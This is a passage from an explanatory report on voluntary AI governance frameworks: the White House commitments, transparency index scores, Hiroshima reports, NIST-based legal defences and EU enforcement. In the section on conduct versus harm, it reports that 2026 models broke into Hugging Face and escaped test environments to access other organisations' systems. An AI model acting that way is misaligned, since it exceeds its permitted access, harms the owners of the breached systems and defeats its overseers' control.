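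The study can't establish how much the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories had an average score of 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups signed more than 15 months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business already fitted the commitments better. To measure the effect of signing, they would have needed scores from before July 2023 and scores for companies that never signed.

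### Whether developers are becoming more open

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. It has results from several years, unlike the study of the White House commitments, though it isn't based on any one government code.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that the average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models.

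The fall is partly a result of changes to the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Six of the 13 companies hadn't submitted reports, so Wan and colleagues had to collect the information themselves. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, because they can fill gaps that a researcher can't.

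But some developers became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Between the two editions, Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. OpenAI came first in the study of the White House commitments but second from last among the six companies assessed in all three years. A company can keep more of its promises than its rivals do and still disclose little beyond what it promised.

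The rise in 2024 is better evidence that voluntary pressure can work. That year, the researchers asked developers to submit reports and talked with their staff for months. Every company assessed in both years published something new, and the average company did so on about 17 of the 100 indicators. Some disclosures took little effort, such as confirming that a company hadn't paid people to create training data. Others, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, were new for several companies. No law required these disclosures, but the companies knew that the researchers would ask specific questions and publish the answers.

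In the 2025 edition, signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than non-signatories, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies. This is weak evidence that signing changed anything, because the comparison covers only 13 companies and cannot separate the code's effect from any earlier differences between those that signed and those that didn't.

### What companies wrote in the Hiroshima reports

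By late November 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports under the Hiroshima scheme, nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Bogen and colleagues read all the reports, surveyed 110 people in the field and interviewed some of those involved.

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Most didn't clearly separate current practices from planned ones. They described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave an error rate or a benchmark score, so readers usually can't tell whether these procedures work.

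The questions were partly to blame, because many took the form "Does your organisation do X?", which a company can answer at length without giving evidence. The bank, for example, could answer "we test our chatbot regularly with a diverse team of experts" and leave out the test result that it put on its info card.

According to OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants found that writing the reports clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. This is evidence that procedures changed, but it comes from the participants themselves, who volunteered and may remember the exercise favorably.

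In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, Hersey (2025) noticed that companies cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of the conduct described in these voluntary reports may therefore be preparation for binding law, which makes it even harder to credit the Hiroshima code for it.

The OECD has since released a second version of the scheme, meant to attract a wider range of organisations. Reports submitted by 1 September 2026 will feed into its next review, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. If companies that reported in 2025 report again, readers will be able to check whether they have put their 2025 plans into practice.

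### Counting the users of a framework

The NIST framework and AI Verify are meant for a much larger group than these developers, and it is harder to know who uses them. Anyone can download NIST's documents, and a company doesn't have to tell NIST that it has adopted them. Singapore's count of 30 tested applications covers only participants in its pilot and sandbox, so it doesn't show how many companies fill in the AI Verify checklist.

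A survey can easily overstate adoption. Suppose a researcher writes to 10,000 companies, 500 reply, and 300 of those claim to use the NIST framework. A headline might report 60% adoption, but only 3% of the companies contacted said they use it. The true rate could be anywhere between the two, and is probably closer to 3%, because companies that have never heard of the framework have little reason to reply.

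Adoption figures are also hard to interpret without knowing who was asked and what counted as "use." One company may have worked through all 212 actions in the generative AI profile, while another may have copied the four function names into a policy. It would be more informative to ask companies how many AI systems they have in their inventory, when they last updated the entries, and whether a test result has ever delayed a launch.

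Awareness is easier to measure than use, but we can't learn much from it. About half of the respondents to the survey by Bogen and colleagues knew of the Hiroshima scheme but didn't know it in detail. Researchers were the largest group among them, so awareness is probably lower among ordinary banks and retailers.

### From better conduct to less harm

These studies score companies on what they disclose or claim to do. None of them measures harm, which a company can cause even if it does everything on a list.

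For example, Wang and colleagues gave full marks for red teaming only to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the tests had to cover risks including cyber capabilities. In 2026, models from both companies got into outside systems without permission. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems.

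Red teaming may still have been useful, because the models of 2026 were far more capable than those of 2024 and nobody knows how many incidents the tests prevented. But a high score for conduct cannot be treated as evidence of safety.

A company may also find a risk and then ignore it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, giving someone the power to act on test results would have helped more than another round of testing. The board committees in the new accord are supposed to provide that power, so the accord is better judged by whether they ever delay a model than by whether they meet.

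### How a voluntary text gains force

The bank can turn parts of a voluntary framework into obligations by putting them in a contract. A clause such as "the supplier follows the NIST framework" would be hard to enforce, because the framework lets users choose the parts that suit them. The bank would do better to require 30 days' notice of a new model version, a copy of the developer's latest safety tests, and a report within 24 hours of any leak. If the developer changes the model without notice, it has broken the contract, regardless of what NIST's documents recommend.

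Large buyers can do the same through procurement. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large companies consider Hiroshima reports when choosing suppliers. The transparency index gives some reason to think that buyers have influence, since its three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers probably ask harder questions than users of free chatbots. A small bank has less influence over a large developer, but it can still choose between two suppliers based on what they will put in writing.

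Insurance could work similarly. An insurer might ask for the bank's test results and incident log, and charge more or refuse cover if they were poor. The bank would then have a financial reason to keep accurate records, particularly if a false answer on the application could cost it a payout.

A public promise can also have legal consequences. Consumer protection law in many countries prohibits misleading claims, so a bank that advertised its AI system as "independently tested" without hiring a tester could be liable, even though no law required the test.

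Legislators can go further by naming a voluntary framework in a statute. Texas did this in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026. The act gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

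The defence covers only actions that the state's attorney general brings under that act, so it wouldn't protect the bank from a customer's claim over a wrong fee. The company must also have found the violation itself, which it is unlikely to do if nobody uses its written policies. The act doesn't specify how many of the 212 actions amount to substantial compliance. Because the act refers to the latest version of the profile, NIST could change what Texas companies need to do by revising it, without a vote in Texas.

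Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which covered high-risk uses such as lending, contained a similar defence for companies that followed NIST's general framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators then postponed its start from February to June 2026 and kept debating changes. Summaries of the 2024 text may be out of date, so a company that lends in Colorado should read the current law before relying on the defence.

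The EU combines a voluntary code with a regulator. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own complaints channel, which a bank in the EU could use if it couldn't get proper technical documentation from the model's developer.

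### The arguments for and against

Supporters point out that voluntary frameworks are quick to introduce. The first seven companies made their commitments to the White House about eight months after generative AI reached a mass audience. The EU's AI Act became law a year after that. The AI Office could not enforce the Act's rules for model developers until August 2026, and the main duties for high-risk uses now start in December 2027. A company that waited for binding rules would have had no guidance for years.

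Critics can answer that the companies signed quickly but were slow to do what they promised. More than 15 months later, researchers could find public evidence that the companies had kept about half of their promises. That is still an improvement if signing led to it, but nobody has shown how much the companies would have done anyway.

Voluntary frameworks also allow companies to learn from one another. Nobody knew in 2023 how best to test a chatbot, and a law passed then might have required methods that soon turned out to be poor. Under a voluntary framework, companies can try different approaches and copy what works, but they have to share their results, including the bad ones. Participants in the Hiroshima scheme strongly objected to any ranking of their reports because it could penalise honesty. Their objection is reasonable, since a company that admits to a 4% failure rate looks worse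 than one that gives no figure. It would be better to ask every company for the same few figures than to accept vague reports, because any omission would then be noticeable. Bogen and colleagues similarly recommend more structured questions, some quantitative measures, and a note of which parts of a report an outsider has audited.

Good evidence supports the objection that companies pick the easy parts. All 16 signatories told the public what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, while only five published safety evaluations. But some selection is sensible, because several signatories of the 2023 commitments mostly don't develop models, and it made little sense to ask them for better protection of model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend writing separate commitments for companies with different roles, which would let a company skip commitments that don't apply to it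 and make it harder to skip those that do.

A more serious worry is that a voluntary promise can take the place of a law. According to Basu, the 2026 accord made self-regulation the official American response to a series of AI safety failures. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord mentions that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, but it sets no date or condition for doing so.

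The best reply to this worry is that critics can measure companies against published promises. Wang and colleagues could score the companies only because the White House had published their commitments, and legislators can use such results to decide which promises need to be enforced by law. This reply fails when the public can't read the promises. In August 2026, the White House reviewed a voluntary framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and declined to release it, according to Fortune (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules".

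A company that ignores a voluntary framework pays no fine. Bad publicity is a partial substitute, but the transparency index suggests that it mainly discourages very low scores. The 2025 index covered five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and all five scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues think that large developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

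But penalties need an authority to impose them, and by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU countries had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for supervising AI, according to 高. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that July, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.
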